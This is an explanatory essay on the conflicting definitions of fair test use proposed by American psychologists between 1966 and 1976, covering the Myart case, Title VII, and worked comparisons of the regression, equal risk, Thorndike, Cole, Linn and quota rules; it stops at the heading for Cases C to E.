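# Why the fairness definitions of 1960s and 1970s testing conflict, and what that means for choosing one

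## What were testers trying to decide, and what must a reader know to follow the dispute?

Between 1966 and 1976, American psychologists and statisticians proposed several exact definitions of what it means to use a test fairly when choosing people for jobs or college places. Anyone with the right data could check by arithmetic whether a procedure met a given definition. But the definitions conflict, even in ordinary cases. When two groups of applicants differ in how often they would succeed, and the test predicts success imperfectly, a procedure that satisfies one definition will generally violate others. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, a history written for machine learning researchers, report that this work more or less stopped after 1976 without agreement on a definition.

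All the definitions concern a college or an employer that has more applicants than places. It has a test score (X) for each applicant, but it will learn the outcome it cares about (Y), such as first-year grades or job performance, only later. Writers at the time called this outcome "the criterion". In the simplest procedure, the college selects everyone who scores above a cutoff. An applicant counts as a success if the outcome reaches a stated pass mark.

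The college sees outcomes only for the applicants it admits, so it never learns whether those it rejected would have done well. Drawing on Robert Guion's 1966 writing about employment discrimination, Hutchinson and Mitchell make the related point that success and failure can be observed after selection, but an applicant's probability of success never can, so someone has to estimate it with a model. Most of the definitions rely on such an estimate.

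### The Civil Rights Act and the Myart case

Testers knew about group differences in scores well before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 made it possible to break federal law by misjudging a test's fairness. Patterson notes in *Employment Testing and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* that psychologists had long understood that some tests screened out minorities and women disproportionately. In *Testing of Culturally Different Groups*, Campbell (1964) of the Educational Testing Service reviewed how well tests predicted the performance of Black students in integrated and segregated colleges.

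The *Civil Rights Act of 1964* prohibited racial discrimination in two areas that mattered for testing. Title VI covers programs that receive federal money, including those at universities. Title VII covers employers, and took effect in July 1965 for firms with at least 100 employees and three years later for those with at least 25.

While the bill was before Congress, a dispute over one job applicant brought tests into the debate. In July 1963 Leon Myart, a Black man trained to service radios and televisions, applied for a job adjusting television sets at a Motorola plant near Chicago. Motorola gave him a five-minute test of general ability, recorded his score as four, below the required six, and did not hire him. Myart complained to the Illinois Fair Employment Practices Commission. In February 1964 the commission's hearing examiner found that Myart had passed the test and that Motorola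 had discriminated.

The examiner also condemned the test itself. Kovarsky (1966), in *The Harlequinesque Motorola Decision and Its Implications*, thought this unfortunate because the man had passed, so there was no need to rule on the test's quality. The examiner called the test "obsolete" because its norms came from "advantaged groups", and said any replacement had to "reflect and equate inequalities and environmental factors" among the disadvantaged (Congressional Record, 1964). He gave no method for telling whether a test does that.

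Senators hostile to the bill took the ruling as a preview of federal policy. Clifford Case of New Jersey, who supported the bill, answered with a memorandum that the Congressional Record prints in full. It argued that Title VII would not let a court strike down a test for the reasons the examiner gave, and would not force an employer to lower its job qualifications because proportionately fewer Black applicants met them. Its example was an employer who wants electronic engineers with doctorates.

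The examiner took a group's disadvantages as evidence against the test, while the memorandum treated a passing score as if it were itself a qualification, like the doctorate. Neither addressed whether people who scored four were worse at adjusting television sets than people who scored six, which is what Motorola needed to learn from the test.

Despite Case's assurances, Senator John Tower of Texas proposed an amendment to protect ability tests. Case objected that it would protect any professionally designed test, "whether it was a good test or not". The Senate rejected the amendment on 11 June 1964 by 49 votes to 38, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 316*. Two days later Tower offered a substitute, which the Senate adopted. The Supreme Court recounted this history in its 1971 opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (reproduced by FindLaw) and traced the Senate debate about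 testing to the Myart ruling.

Tower's substitute became section 703(h) of the Act, which allows an employer to act on the results of a "professionally developed ability test" provided that the test is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". "Used" is harder to interpret than "designed" or "intended", which are familiar legal ideas, because an employer with no ill will might still use a test in a discriminatory way, and the Act does not define how to recognize this from test scores. The answer could not simply be that employers must give preferential treatment to correct a numerical imbalance between groups, because section 703(j) says that nothing in Title VII requires this. Psychologists who wanted to advise a personnel office therefore had to find their own standard. Cole's *Bias in Selection*, a report for the American College Testing Program, accordingly framed the issue as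 bias in the *use* of tests to select minority applicants.

Myart got nothing, and no body above the examiner ever decided whether the test was unfair. Kovarsky reports that the full commission declined to rule on the test and replaced the order to hire Myart with a $1,000 award, which a Chicago court cancelled because the commission had no power to make it. In 1966 the Illinois Supreme Court also reversed the finding of discrimination, holding that the evidence did not establish that Motorola had falsified the score.

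### Four cells and four rates

Suppose 100 people from one group apply. To make the arithmetic possible, suppose also that we know what outcome each would achieve if selected, though in reality we wouldn't. Each person then falls into one of four cells. The counts here are invented.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Rejected | 20 | 40 | 60 |
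| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Nearly everything in the later dispute comes down to four rates that one can read from such a table:

- The base rate is the share of applicants who would succeed if selected: 50 of 100, or 50%.
- The selection rate is the share of applicants whom the college selects: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- The selected share of those who would succeed is 30 of 50, or 60%.
- The successful share of those selected is 30 of 40, or 75%.

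The last two figures are easy to confuse because both count the same 30 people but divide by different totals. The 60% matters to an able applicant who wants to know the chance of being hired, while the 75% matters to an employer who wants to know how many new hires will work out. Machine learning researchers call these the true positive rate and the positive predictive value, respectively.

Moving the cutoff pushes these two rates in opposite directions. If the college lowers its cutoff and admits 55 people, it might admit 37 of the 50 who would succeed, along with 18 who would fail. It then selects 74% of those who would succeed, up from 60%, but 67% of those it selects would succeed, down from 75%. The base rate stays at 50% because it describes all the applicants, not just those selected.

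In practice the college sees only the top row. It knows that it turned 60 people away, but to estimate how they split into 20 and 40, it needs some account of how scores relate to outcomes.

### Correlation, regression and the normal model

The correlation between test score and outcome, written r, measures how closely the two follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the score determines the outcome exactly and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. In the disputed cases, r is between 0 and 1, so higher scorers do better on average, but many people do better or worse than their scores predict.

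A regression line turns the correlation into predictions. For each test score it gives the average outcome to expect:

predicted Y = average Y + r × (SD of Y ÷ SD of X) × (X − average X)

SD stands for standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. In an invented example, a test has an average of 50 and an SD of 10, college grades have an average of 2.5 and an SD of 0.5, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Each extra test point adds 0.025 to the predicted grade. An applicant who scores 60 is one SD above average on the test, but the line predicts a grade of 2.75, only half an SD above average. Predictions shrink toward the average whenever the correlation is below 1, and they shrink more when the correlation is weaker.

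A second regression line gives the average test score of people with a given outcome. Students who earn a grade of 3.0, one SD above average, have an average test score of 55, whereas reading the first line backwards would give 70. The two lines coincide only when the test predicts perfectly. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the psychologist Robert Thorndike mentioned this second line almost as an aside in 1971, and that others soon built on the idea behind it.

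Much of the period's mathematics also assumes that scores and outcomes within each group follow a two-variable normal distribution. Scores and outcomes each form a bell curve. Among people with the same score, outcomes form a narrower bell curve centred on the regression line and equally wide at every score. Two averages, two SDs and a correlation then completely describe how scores and outcomes are distributed in a group.

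The assumption is convenient because it lets a college convert a test score into a chance of success. If the pass mark is a grade of 2.5, an applicant in the example who scores 60 has about a 72% chance of reaching it, one who scores 50 has an even chance, and one who scores 40 has about a 28% chance. Adding up these chances over all applicants fills in the four-cell table, including the bottom row. If the college selected on the test score alone and the model is right, the line it fits to the students it admitted also applies to those it rejected. But the model may be wrong, since grades have a ceiling, and the college can't check the line below its old cutoff because it has no outcomes there. Some of the period's results also depend on the assumption more than their authors acknowledged. For example, Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that formulas the psychologist Richard Darlington published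 in 1971 hold only under joint normality, a condition he did not mention.

### What a gap in average scores can show

Public argument about tests often starts from a gap in average scores or pass rates. For example, in a 1966 case that the *Griggs* opinion cites, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Title VII created, found that 58% of white test takers passed a battery of employment tests, compared with 6% of Black test takers.

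A figure like that is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to determine whether the test is unfair, because the same gap can arise in very different circumstances. Suppose the applicants in the invented example above are group A, and a group B takes the same test and averages 40 instead of 50. If group B's members average a 2.25 in their grades when they attend the college, they do as well as group A's line predicts for a score of 40, and the gap in scores matches a gap in later performance. Now suppose instead that group B's grades average 2.5, the same as group A's. The ten-point gap in scores is still there, but it no longer matches any difference in college grades, and a group B student who scored 40 does as well on average as a group A student who scored 50.

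So a gap in average scores does not show that a test is unfair, or that it is fair because the groups really differ in what the college cares about. Equal averages do not show whether a test is fair either. If both groups averaged 50 on the test and group B went on to earn better grades, the test would have missed a difference between them. Thorndike held that a judgment of fairness must rest on the inferences people draw from scores, "rather than on a comparison of mean scores in the two populations". He also warned that the argument so far had assumed the outcome measure was fair, when grades and supervisors' ratings can be biased too.

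Outcome data do not end the argument, however. Go back to the first supposition, in which one line fits both groups, and let the groups also share the same SDs and the same correlation of 0.5. Applicants with equal scores now have equal chances of success whichever group they come from. Apply one cutoff of 50 to everybody, with the pass mark still at 2.5:

| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
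| Base rate | 50% | 31% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 16% |
| Selected share of those who would succeed | 67% | 32% |
| Successful share of those selected | 67% | 61% |

Group B's base rate is about three fifths of group A's, but its selection rate is less than a third of group A's. Members of group B who would succeed are about half as likely to be selected as those in group A. Among those selected, group B succeeds a little less often because a larger share of its selected members score just above the cutoff.

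This procedure treats equal scores equally, and equal scores mean the same thing in both groups, yet all four rates come out lower for group B. Anyone who calls it fair or unfair has to say which quantity should match across groups. If a college lowers group B's cutoff to equalize one rate, the change will shift others, sometimes away from equality. Anne Cleary, Thorndike, Cole and others each chose a different quantity, for reasons that are hard to dismiss. The puzzle is why these quantities generally cannot all match at once, and what could justify choosing one over the others.

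## What did each definition of fair selection require?

### Equal prospects, equal chances of hiring

The psychologist Robert Guion offered the earliest of the definitions in a 1966 article on employment tests. Unfair discrimination, in the words that Cole quotes from him, exists when "persons with equal probabilities of success on the job" do not have equal chances of getting it. As a formula, for every chance of success p:

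P(hired | chance of success p, group A) = P(hired | chance of success p, group B)

Here P(hired | ...) stands for the share hired among the people whom the words after the bar describe.

Guion's definition required that individual applicants with the same chance of doing the job well, say 60%, have the same chance of being hired. It does not require employers to prefer applicants with better prospects, so hiring at random would satisfy it. It is also hard to apply, because any estimate of an applicant's chance of success depends on what the employer knows. Two applicants with the same test score may look equally promising until the employer sees their school records.

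Guion thought good intentions would not be enough, remarking that "ethical responsibility begins with technical competence" (quoted in Hutchinson and Mitchell). The technical work began the same year.

### One prediction line for every group

T. Anne Cleary worked at Educational Testing Service (ETS). She and a colleague, Hilton, had just looked for bias in the individual questions of the Preliminary Scholastic Aptitude Test. They concluded that if the test discriminated against Black students, the fault lay in the test as a whole and not in particular sets of questions. Cleary then turned to whole tests and their use in predicting grades. A test is biased against or in favor of a subgroup, wrote Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, if "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup". For every test score x, an unbiased test therefore satisfies:

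average Y in group A at score x = average Y in group B at score x

If a test meets Cleary's definition, one regression line works for every group. If it doesn't, a college that uses one line will forecast grades that are consistently too high for one group or too low for another. Cleary thought the word "unfair" fitted best when the forecast was too low, because those applicants lose places that their later grades would have justified.

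She applied the definition to the college entrance examination, the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT). Earlier research had found that the SAT predicted grades in historically Black colleges about as well as it did for white students elsewhere. The evidence from integrated colleges was less clear. In 1963 Clark and Plotkin had studied Black students who sought aid to attend interracial colleges between 1952 and 1956, and found that they did far better than their scores suggested. SAT scores distinguished students who finished with high averages from those who finished with low ones, but did not distinguish graduates from dropouts.

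Cleary was not convinced that the test was at fault. Complete records existed only for a highly selected set of students, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Clark and Plotkin also gave a grade the same weight whichever college awarded it, a problem Campbell had raised. If the most able students went to the most selective colleges and earned lower grades there than they would have elsewhere, the link between scores and grades would look weaker than it was. Comparing students within the same college avoids this problem.

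Cleary had trouble finding integrated colleges with enough Black students to study, and ended up with three. Administrators and faculty tended to overestimate the number on their campuses, and at some colleges a count showed too few for an analysis. Most colleges also kept no record of race.

The first was a state-supported eastern college with about 5,000 students, all men. To identify the Black students, two people independently examined the photographs in the student identification files, and a third judged the cases where they differed. When they could not agree, they classified the student as white. They changed one classification after checking against a list from the NAACP, the civil rights organization. Cleary then compared all the Black students with two samples of white students, one random and one matched to the Black students on curriculum and class year. The matching mattered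 because grades may not mean the same thing in different curricula, so prediction lines could differ simply because the two groups took different courses.

The second college, in the east, had about 10,000 full-time students. There, 148 Black students were identified from the photographs, of whom 84 were freshmen in liberal arts. The third college was in the southwest. Cleary predicted grades from SAT scores and, where she could, from high school class rank. She used analysis of covariance to test whether the regression lines differed in slope or height by more than chance would produce.

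Cleary found no significant difference at the two eastern colleges. At the southwestern college the lines differed, but the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn. By her definition, the SAT was slightly biased in their favor there. She warned that three colleges did not represent the full range of American colleges, and she drew no general conclusion. With samples of this size, failing to find a difference is also not strong evidence that there is none.

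In a larger study, *Test Bias*, Temp (1971) compared predictions for Black and white freshmen at 13 integrated institutions, looking especially for cases where a procedure suited to white students would underpredict Black students' grades. Cole, drawing on Cleary, Temp and a 1970 study of the University of Illinois, reported that the minority group's line was very rarely parallel to and above the majority's, at least in college admissions. Hutchinson and Mitchell say that later and larger studies also found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades. They add that the grades may be more biased than the test, which comparing lines cannot reveal.

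Cleary published the work in a journal as *Test Bias* (1968), and later writers usually cite that version. By 1973, Flaugher was already calling her model the "traditional" one in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*.

Cole spelled out the natural extension for cases where the lines differ, in which the college uses a separate line for each group and takes the applicants with the highest predicted grades. The test cutoffs may then differ, but the predicted outcome at the cutoff is the same in every group. This gives the college the best class it can predict from the information it has, and removes the consistent errors that concerned Cleary. However, two applicants with the same score may get different decisions because of their group. Jinghua Liu and Neil Dorans, in their chapter of Dorans and Cook's *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement* (2016), note that people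 may regard this as unfair too. They would rather find additional predictors that bring the lines together, but admit that this is not easy.

### The same risk at the cutoff

In 1971 Einhorn and Bass turned Guion's principle into a procedure for setting cutoffs. The employer first decides how much risk to take on the least promising person hired. If the employer wants at least a 70% chance of success, each group's cutoff goes at the score where its members have a 70% chance:

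P(success | score at group A's cutoff, group A) = P(success | score at group B's cutoff, group B)

The equal risk definition removes the looseness in Guion's wording by accepting everyone whose chance of success is above the required level and rejecting everyone below it. An applicant can no longer lose a place to someone from another group who is less likely to succeed.

Under the normal model, the calculation uses the standard error of estimate, which is the standard deviation of outcomes around the regression line. An applicant has a 70% chance of success when the predicted outcome is about half a standard error above the pass mark. In the earlier example, where the pass mark is a grade of 2.5 and the correlation is 0.5, the standard error is 0.43 grade points. A college that wants a 70% chance therefore needs a predicted grade of about 2.73, which corresponds to a test score of 59.

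The equal risk definition gives the same cutoffs as the regression definition when one regression line fits both groups and outcomes scatter around it equally in each. The cutoffs differ when the test predicts better for one group than for the other, and both definitions then work against the group for which it predicts less well.

Suppose group C has the same average and spread of scores and grades as group A, but a correlation between scores and grades of only 0.3. Half of each group would succeed. The college sets group A's cutoff at 60, where the predicted grade is 2.75 and the chance of success is 72%. A weaker correlation pulls predictions closer to the average, so a member of group C needs a score of about 67 for the same predicted grade. Under the regression definition, the college therefore selects 16% of group A and 5% of group C.

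The equal risk definition raises the cutoff further, to about 68. Grades in group C also scatter more widely around the line, so a predicted grade of 2.75 gives less than a 72% chance. At the new cutoff, the college selects only 3% of group C. Cole observed that these procedures raise a cutoff when prediction is poor, though one might intuitively lower it to compensate.

The effect depends on the college being selective, and in the disputed cases places were scarce. If the college required only a predicted grade below group C's average, the same pull toward the average would help group C, since even its low scorers would have predicted grades near 2.5.

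An employer could reasonably answer Cole that a score of 60 in group C goes with a 62% chance of success instead of 72%, so ignoring the difference means taking a larger risk on some applicants than on others. Cole's reply was that the institution chose the test, so applicants should not suffer for its failure to find a better one. She called the Einhorn and Bass procedure "the employer's model" because the employer chooses the level of risk. The procedure treats applicants with equal estimated prospects alike, but the estimates are only as good as the employer's test.

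### Selection in proportion to success

Cleary had asked whether a test was biased, but in a 1971 paper Robert Thorndike wanted attention on "fair use of the test scores" instead. One can check Cleary's condition before anyone decides how many people to admit. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that this suited a researcher at ETS, which could not know in advance how many places each college would have or exactly who would apply. Thorndike's definition can be applied only after someone has set a pass mark and a cutoff for each group, so the same test can be fair by his standard at one college and unfair at another.

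His reason for leaving Cleary shows up when one line fits both groups perfectly. In the earlier example groups A and B are one SD apart on the test, and with a correlation of 0.5 the line converts this into a gap in grades of only half an SD. In general, when both groups share a line and have the same spreads:

gap in outcomes, in SDs = r × gap in scores, in SDs

Because r is below 1, the groups differ more on the test than on the outcome it predicts. With a single cutoff of 50, the college selects 50% of group A and 16% of group B, although 50% of group A and 31% of group B would succeed. The predictions are not consistently too high or too low for either group, but group B gets a much smaller share of the places than its share of the people who would succeed.

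A less predictive test can make this problem much worse and still pass Cleary's check. Suppose the gap in grades stays at half an SD but the correlation falls to 0.25. One regression line then fits both groups if their average scores are two SDs apart. A cutoff at group A's average score would select only about 2% of group B, even though 31% of the group would still succeed.

Thorndike proposed that cutoffs should qualify applicants "in proportion to the fraction of the two groups reaching a specified level" of later performance. This is the constant ratio definition:

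selection rate in A ÷ base rate in A = selection rate in B ÷ base rate in B

In Cole's illustration, if 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the college's selection rates for the two groups should be in the ratio 50 to 80. In the example with groups A and B, a college that keeps group A's cutoff at 50 would lower group B's to 45 and select 31% of group B. If the number of places were fixed, the college would also have to raise group A's cutoff, but the ratio of the two selection rates would stay the same.

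The definition protects each group's share of the places. Cole considered it closer to the applicant's point of view than the regression or equal risk definitions, because it keeps a college from selecting too many applicants from the group whose outcomes the college predicts more accurately.

Some individual applicants will object to Thorndike's rule. With cutoffs of 50 and 45, the college turns away a member of group A who scores 49 and has a 48% chance of success, and admits a member of group B who scores 46 and has a 41% chance. The equal risk definition forbids this. A defender of Thorndike's rule can answer that the single cutoff was not neutral toward people who would succeed, since it selected 67% of them in group A and 32% in group B. The test's errors harm someone under either arrangement, and Thorndike's rule limits how much of that harm falls on the lower-scoring group as a whole.

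The ratio is harder to defend as a complete account of fair selection, because it does not depend on whether the test works. *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a 1979 report from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes that it is insensitive to the size of the correlation between test and outcome. The ratio uses only two totals from each group, the number selected and the number who would succeed, and the people selected need not be the ones who would succeed. A college could replace the test with a lottery that gave applicants in group A a 50% chance of admission and those in group B a 31% chance, and it would satisfy Thorndike's definition exactly. Because the definition only divides places between the groups, able applicants must rely on the college's self-interest in admitting the highest scorers from each group.

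The pass mark causes more trouble. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* shows that, under the usual assumptions about how scores and outcomes are distributed, someone can make any disparity in selection consistent with Thorndike's standard by choosing the pass mark to suit. Groups A and B make it easy to see why. Their average grades are half an SD apart wherever the pass mark goes, but the proportion between their base rates is not constant:

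| Pass mark | Base rate, group A | Base rate, group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 98% | 93% | 0.95 |
| 2.0 | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 3.33 | 4.8% | 1.5% | 0.32 |

The single cutoff of 50 selects group B at 0.32 times group A's rate. It fails Thorndike's test at the pass mark of 2.5 used so far. If the college instead counts only grades of 3.33 and above as success, the same cutoff passes. A critic could lower the pass mark to 1.5 and demand almost equal selection rates. Unless something outside the definition fixes the pass mark, either side can choose one that gives the verdict it wants.

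The note proposes setting the level of acceptable performance according to how many applicants the college has room for. If it has room for 40% of all its applicants, acceptable performance is the level that 40% of all applicants could reach. The overall selection rate then equals the overall base rate, so Thorndike's rule makes each group's selection rate equal to its own base rate.

This also deals with a puzzle that Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick raised in 1976. Thorndike compared selection rates with success rates, but one could just as well compare rejection rates with failure rates. Suppose a college selects 25% of group A and 15% of group B, half of each group's base rate. By Thorndike's ratio this is fair. But the college rejects 75% of group A, where 50% would fail, and 85% of group B, where 69% would fail. The ratios of rejection to failure are 1.5 and 1.2, so group A now appears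 to be treated unfairly. When selection rates equal base rates, rejection rates also equal failure rates, and the two comparisons agree. But acceptable performance then depends on the number of places. A college that built another dormitory would lower its standard for adequate work, even if its courses stayed just as hard.

Even with an agreed pass mark, the ratio depends on how many rejected applicants would have succeeded, which is why Liu and Dorans call it untestable with empirical data. A college could estimate that number from its regression line, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the model. It could also find out by admitting some applicants below its usual cutoff, but that means knowingly admitting people it expects to do worse.

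### Equal chances for those who would succeed

Nancy Cole presented her 1973 definition as a refinement of Thorndike's. His ratio counts everyone the college selects, including those who will fail. Cole counted only those who would succeed, and required that they have "the same probability of being selected whether minority or majority group members":

P(selected | would succeed, group A) = P(selected | would succeed, group B)

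She called this the equal opportunity model, meaning an opportunity to succeed, not just to try. Most later writers call it the conditional probability definition. It benefits an applicant from a group that the college tends to pass over, who can do the work but whose test score does not show it.

Group C shows how Cole's definition differs from the earlier ones. Half of each group would succeed in groups A and C, so Thorndike's ratio gives both a cutoff of 60 and a selection rate of 16%. But the test is worse at identifying those who would succeed in group C, where they have a 22% chance of selection, compared with 25% in group A. To equalize these chances, Cole's definition lowers group C's cutoff to about 59 and selects 19% of the group.

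Under Cole's definition, poor prediction raises a group's selection rate, whereas the regression and equal risk definitions cut it to 5% and 3%. If able applicants' scores are widely spread, a college has to accept lower scores to admit the same fraction of them. Cole regarded this as a merit because having to admit more people from any group whose performance it cannot predict well gives the college a reason to look for better predictors. She also allowed the college to use different predictors for different groups.

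The definition sets no requirement for applicants who would fail, and some of them also gain from it. In this example, applicants who would fail have about a 6% chance of being selected in group A and about a 12% chance in group C. Of those selected, 80% succeed in group A and 67% in group C. Someone who wants to keep out applicants who would fail could argue that they should have equal chances of *rejection* in both groups, which would give a different cutoff. Petersen and Novick raised this objection to both Cole's and Thorndike's definitions.

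Cole answered the worry about failures by weighing the institution's interests against the applicant's. An institution that invests heavily in each person it selects has good reason to want those most likely to succeed. Where the investment is smaller, and especially where the institution is a public college or a government agency, she thought the able applicant's claim to an equal chance should come first. In her hypothetical cases, the overall success rate among those selected fell only modestly. She admitted that her definition, like Thorndike's and the equal risk definition, divides people into successes and failures, while institutions often care how well someone succeeds. She replied that a college already draws such a line when it grants a degree to anyone who meets its minimum.

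Cole's definition is also open to the lottery objection. If a college gives every applicant the same 20% chance, those who would succeed have a 20% chance in every group. The college can therefore satisfy the definition without being any good at finding them. Cole pointed out that better tests benefit both the institution and the applicants who would succeed, but her definition does not require better tests. Like Thorndike's ratio, it also depends on outcomes that the college never sees.

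### Equal success among those selected

There is one comparison that a college can make entirely from its own records, which is how many of the people it admitted from each group went on to succeed. Linn (1973), in *Fair Test Use in Selection*, set out the corresponding condition, now known as the equal probability definition:

P(success | selected, group A) = P(success | selected, group B)

According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Linn introduced this condition without advocating it. They count him among several writers who defined conditions to explore the possibilities, and quote his later warning that "Values are implicit in the models." The FAA report describes the condition as concerned with people who already have the job. An employer who meets it can expect new hires from each group to succeed equally often, and has no statistical reason to trust one group's hires less.

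This success rate is an average over everyone above the cutoff, so it depends on how far above the cutoff they score. That is why the single cutoff of 50 gave success rates of 67% in group A and 61% in group B, even though equal scores meant equal chances. To equalize the rates while keeping group A's cutoff at 50, the college would have to raise group B's to 53, which would cut group B's selection rate from 16% to about 10%. The college would then reject a member of group B who scores 52 and has a 55% chance of success, but accept a member of group A who scores 50 and has a 50% chance.

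Poor prediction makes the problem worse. When group A's cutoff is 60, 80% of those selected from it succeed. To get the same success rate in group C, the college would have to set that group's cutoff at about 74 and select fewer than 1% of its members, even though half the group could do the work. The condition may still be useful as a check on how hires turn out, but as a rule for setting cutoffs it can be harsher on a poorly predicted group than any of the other definitions.

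Accounts of the period disagree about who proposed the conditional probability and equal probability definitions. The FAA report credits Richard Darlington with the first and Einhorn and Bass with the second, both in 1971. Hutchinson and Mitchell credit Cole with the first and Linn with the second, both in 1973. Crediting Darlington has some basis, since he had expressed several ideas of fairness as conditions on correlations, and Cole noted that her model satisfies one of them, though she said she had reached the model for an entirely different reason.

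The attribution to Einhorn and Bass is a more important mistake. They equalized the chance of success for applicants at the cutoff, while the other condition equalizes the average chance for everyone above it. In the example with groups A and B, the single cutoff of 50 satisfies Einhorn and Bass because an applicant at the cutoff has a 50% chance of success in both groups. It violates the other condition because the success rates among those selected are 67% and 61%. Linn may have started the confusion by citing earlier writers, including Guion, as the source of his definition. Hutchinson and Mitchell, following Petersen and Novick, call this a seeming misattribution.

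The three definitions that use the four-cell table are noisy at the sample sizes employers often have. The FAA trained air traffic controllers in a pass/fail program and needed to know whether it could apply these definitions. Its researchers simulated samples of 1,000 people, using correlations of 0.3 and 0.4, and randomly assigned 100 people in each sample to a "minority" group. Both groups came from the same population, so any difference between them was due to chance. On average the groups matched by all three definitions, but in individual comparisons one group's figure could be as much as 15% above the other's for Thorndike's ratio and 20% for the other two. An employer with 100 minority applicants could therefore find a sizable violation of any of these definitions when nothing was wrong. The simulation gave no statistical reason to prefer one of them.

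### Fixed quotas

Cole included one more kind of definition, which needs no outcome data at all. Under a quota, fairness consists in giving each group a share of the places that someone has decided on beforehand:

number selected from the group ÷ total number selected = the group's fixed share

A quota might split the places equally between men and women, or match a minority's share of the general population. If 100 members of a group apply to a college with 50 places and the group's quota is half the places, the college selects 25 of them by setting the group's cutoff to admit its top quarter. Selection rates are equal across groups only if each group's quota matches its share of the applicants.

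Quotas protect a group's representation and most directly benefit the highest scorers among its members who would otherwise have missed the cutoff. Like Thorndike's rule, a quota leads to separate cutoffs, but Thorndike based each group's share on how many of its members would succeed. If new evidence showed that more of a group's applicants would succeed, his rule would give the group more places, while a quota would stay the same.

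Cole objected that a quota puts other considerations above the outcome. If the quota is much larger than the number of applicants who can do the work, the institution may select many people who then fail, which harms them as well as the institution. She did not dismiss quotas, however, because they make a social judgment explicit, which may be appropriate when a society has decided to favor a group's entry into a college or occupation. Darlington proposed instead to state how much that entry was worth and add that value to the prediction, so that the outcome still counted.

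## How differently do the definitions treat the same applicants?

Cole applied the rules to one admissions problem. A college has 100 places and 500 applicants, 100 from a minority group and 400 from the majority. Scores and outcomes follow the normal model in both groups, and the college knows every average, standard deviation and correlation. It must fill exactly 100 places under any rule, so a lower cutoff for one group means a higher cutoff for the other.

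Cole varied the averages and correlations to produce five cases, A to E. She compared the regression and equal risk rules, Thorndike's, her own, and Darlington's, which adds a stated bonus to the predicted outcomes of minority applicants. Su's 1976 doctoral dissertation at the City University of New York, *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection*, lists the cutoffs for all five cases. Readers can convert those cutoffs into the share of each group selected using a table of the normal distribution.

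### Case B: one prediction line, different averages

Case B is the earlier example of groups A and B, with group B as the minority. The same regression line fits both groups, but the minority averages 40 on the test and the majority averages 50. About 31% of the minority would succeed, compared with 50% of the majority.

Under the regression rule, equal scores mean equal predicted grades, so both groups get the same cutoff. A cutoff of 57.1 admits the 100 people the college needs from the two groups together. It is 0.71 SDs above the majority's average and 1.71 above the minority's, and it admits 23.9% of the majority, or about 96 people, and 4.5% of the minority by Cole's figures (4.37% by Su's program). The equal risk rule gives the same cutoff here. An applicant at 57.1 has a 66% chance of success in either group.

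Thorndike's rule starts from the base rates. The minority's is 0.617 times the majority's, so its selection rate must be 0.617 times the majority's too. If the college selects a share s of the majority, then

400 × s + 100 × 0.617 × s = 100

which gives an s of just under 22%, and a little over 13% for the minority. The college then looks up the scores that cut off those shares, 57.8 and 51.1.

Cole's own rule requires trial and error. The college picks a trial cutoff for the minority and calculates what fraction of the minority applicants who would succeed score above it. It then finds the majority cutoff that admits the same fraction of the majority applicants who would succeed. If the two cutoffs together don't admit exactly 100 people, the college tries another minority cutoff. The final cutoffs are 49.8 for the minority and 58.1 for the majority, and each admits 32% of the applicants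 in its group who would succeed.

Darlington's rule needs a value for the bonus, which he called k. Cole set it at half an SD of the outcome, or 0.25 grade points here. Ten test points correspond to 0.25 grade points on the regression line, so the minority's cutoff is ten points below the majority's. Since the minority's average is also ten points lower, the college admits the top 20% of each group. The equal rates are a coincidence of these numbers, and a different k would make them unequal.

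| Rule | Minority cutoff | Majority cutoff | Minority selected | Majority selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 57.1 | 57.1 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Equal risk | 57.1 | 57.1 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | 51.1 | 57.8 | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole | 49.8 | 58.1 | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington, k = 0.5 | 48.4 | 58.4 | 20% | 20% |

Cole left out the equal probability definition that Linn described, but the same method works for it. Cutoffs of about 58.8 for the minority and 57.0 for the majority fill the places, and 76% of those selected from each group succeed. Only 3% of minority applicants get in, fewer than under any rule in the table.

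Most of the 500 applicants would get the same decision under every rule. Going from the single cutoff to Cole's pair of cutoffs moves 12 of the 100 places from the majority to the minority, which nearly quadruples the minority's places. Suppose a minority applicant scores 50 and has an even chance of success, while a majority applicant scores 58 and has a 68% chance. The regression, equal risk and Thorndike rules admit the majority applicant and reject the minority applicant, and Cole's and Darlington's rules do the opposite.

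### Case A: when most of the rules agree

In Case A the minority still averages 40 on the test, but its grades average 2.5, the same as the majority's. Its regression line therefore runs parallel to and above the majority's. This was the situation that most worried writers on test bias.

In Case A, the two groups have equal base rates, spreads and correlations, and every rule but Darlington's selects the top 20% of each group, with cutoffs of 48.4 and 58.4. An applicant at either cutoff has a 69% chance of success, and the rules admit 31% of the applicants in each group who would succeed. This selection also satisfies the equal probability definition. Anyone who accepts any of these definitions would therefore consider a single cutoff unfair in this case.

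Darlington's rule also produced these cutoffs in Case B. The test scores and the people admitted are the same in both cases. But the minority's later grades are lower in Case B, and that alone makes the cutoffs unfair under the other four rules, which required them in Case A.

Darlington's rule differs from the rest in Case A because it adds a bonus to the correction for the different lines. The cutoffs move to 41 and 61, and the college admits 46% of the minority and 13.6% of the majority.

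### Cases C, D and E: when the test predicts differently

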